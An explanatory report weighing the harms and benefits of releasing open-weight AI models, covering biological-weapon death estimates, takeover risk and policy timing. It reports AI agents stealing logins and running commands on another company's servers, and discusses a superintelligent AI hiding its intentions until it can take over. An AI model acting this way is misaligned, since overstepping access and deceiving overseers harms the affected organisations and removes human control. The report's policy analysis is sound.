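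Frank's claim about closed models is only partly right. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the US models it was compared with, and anyone running GLM-5.2 privately can get around its safeguards. Closed models give the same help only when their safeguards fail, which they sometimes do.

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, estimates that open-weight models that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause roughly 100,000 expected deaths a year. Greenblatt thinks such models would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. COVID-19 killed about 30 million people, so an increase of 0.1 percentage points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. His total is higher because it allows for a larger increase, for worse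 pandemics and for the possibility that one attack inspires others.

Greenblatt estimates how many deaths publication adds by comparing it with a world in which no such open-weight model exists and closed models have good safeguards. If Frank is right that closed models already give much the same help as open ones, publication adds fewer deaths than Greenblatt estimates.

The two largely agree on what to do about materials. Greenblatt thinks much better screening of DNA orders, with checks on customers, could remove most of the risk from models at this level. He also suggests filtering virology out of the training data might cut that risk to a half or a third. Neither measure would be enough once models can help design new weapons.

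### When Greenblatt would accept the deaths

Despite his estimate, Greenblatt concluded that publishing such models would probably do more good than harm. He worries much more about AI taking over, which he gives a roughly 30% chance. He expects open weights to reduce that danger by helping safety researchers outside the companies and making the public more aware of what AI can do.

He estimates that AI will kill, in expectation, perhaps 20% of humanity, through a takeover or otherwise. That is about 1.6 billion people, so a year of publication that causes 100,000 deaths still saves lives on balance if it reduces the larger danger by more than one part in 16,000. Someone who thinks the larger danger is a thousand times smaller would need publication to reduce it by more than one part in 16, which is much harder to believe.

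The benefit to research may also be smaller than Greenblatt hoped. A commenter on the post found little sign that safety researchers were using the full-size DeepSeek models, since most worked with much smaller ones. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was uncertain but predicted that researchers would move to somewhat bigger models. He also accepted that publication would matter much less if closed developers gave safety researchers better access. He would not campaign for releasing such models, and he thinks a company that released one on its own authority would be acting aggressively.

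His view changes for more capable models. He expects publication to be harmful once a model can significantly speed up AI research, perhaps by making algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast. He expects the same of models that can copy themselves to other computers and keep running without human help. He is less confident that it applies to models that significantly speed up research into biological weapons.

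Open-weight models were much weaker when he wrote this. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents stole logins and ran commands on another company's servers, and a model would need skills like these to spread on its own. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched Mythos 5 on several hacking tests. That doesn't show it has reached any of his limits, but his argument supports publishing the best models of late 2026 less clearly than those of 2025.

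### Documented harm from open-weight models

The best-documented harm from open models is the production of sexual images of children. According to *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and gets it taken down, has observed over several years that offenders prefer open-source models, which they can use offline, where moderation and detection are unlikely. The marginal risk is fairly clear here, because the alternative is a hosted service that can refuse requests and report users.

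There seems to be no equally well-documented case from 2026 of a serious cyberattack or biological attack that depended on an open-weight model. Such cases would be hard to confirm, because the developer has no record of how people use private copies of its model. The developer of a closed model can see criminals using its service and publish what it finds, as Anthropic has done with an AI-run espionage campaign. Known cases therefore probably understate the share of attacks that involve open-weight models. But a wave of ransomware on the scale that Merz predicts would be hard to miss, so its absence so far is some evidence that the worst forecasts were early.

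### Whether small disasters would come in time

Alexander thinks it is reasonable to wait for clearer evidence of harm. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he argues that people hate making sacrifices to prevent a disaster but react strongly after the first small one. He concludes that campaigners should save their effort for dangers where acting after the first small disaster would be too late.

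He thinks a takeover by superintelligent AI is one of these, because such an AI would hide its intentions until it was ready to win. But he expects open-weight models to add little to that danger as long as closed models stay ahead. Hacking is different, because hacks happen every day and governments would step in long before the internet became unusable.

He applies the same reasoning to biology. The median attack on Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by people outside governments killed no one, and familiar agents such as anthrax don't spread from person to person. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly. An attack that would have killed one person might then kill two, and governments would panic and ban the models.

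Alexander raises the strongest objection himself. Biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one while AI goes from making them twice as deadly to making them a thousand times as deadly. That increase takes about nine doublings. If someone attempts an attack once every five years on average and each doubling takes six months, there is a 41% chance that nobody attempts one in that time. If each doubling takes three months, the chance rises to 64%. Alexander answers that AI would also make attempts more frequent, and that hacking alone would get people's attention.

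A warning also helps only if people act on it. Alexander cites the Hugging Face attack as an example of people reacting after the event. OpenAI tightened its security afterwards, but its staff had earlier let the tests continue despite warnings. By early December, Congress had passed none of the major bills on frontier AI.

Even a prompt ban would leave published models in circulation, including any released after the one that caused the first disaster. If governments act a year after that model was published, and ability doubles every six months, the best public model could be four times as capable as the one that caused the disaster. Alexander's plan is therefore safe only if the world can tolerate the models already public when the ban takes effect.

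A published model that can help with hacking will probably become less dangerous over time. It will still find flaws in old software, but defenders can fix those flaws and use newer closed models to look for others. Defences against a new biological virus improve much more slowly, so a model that can help an amateur make one could remain dangerous for years after a ban.
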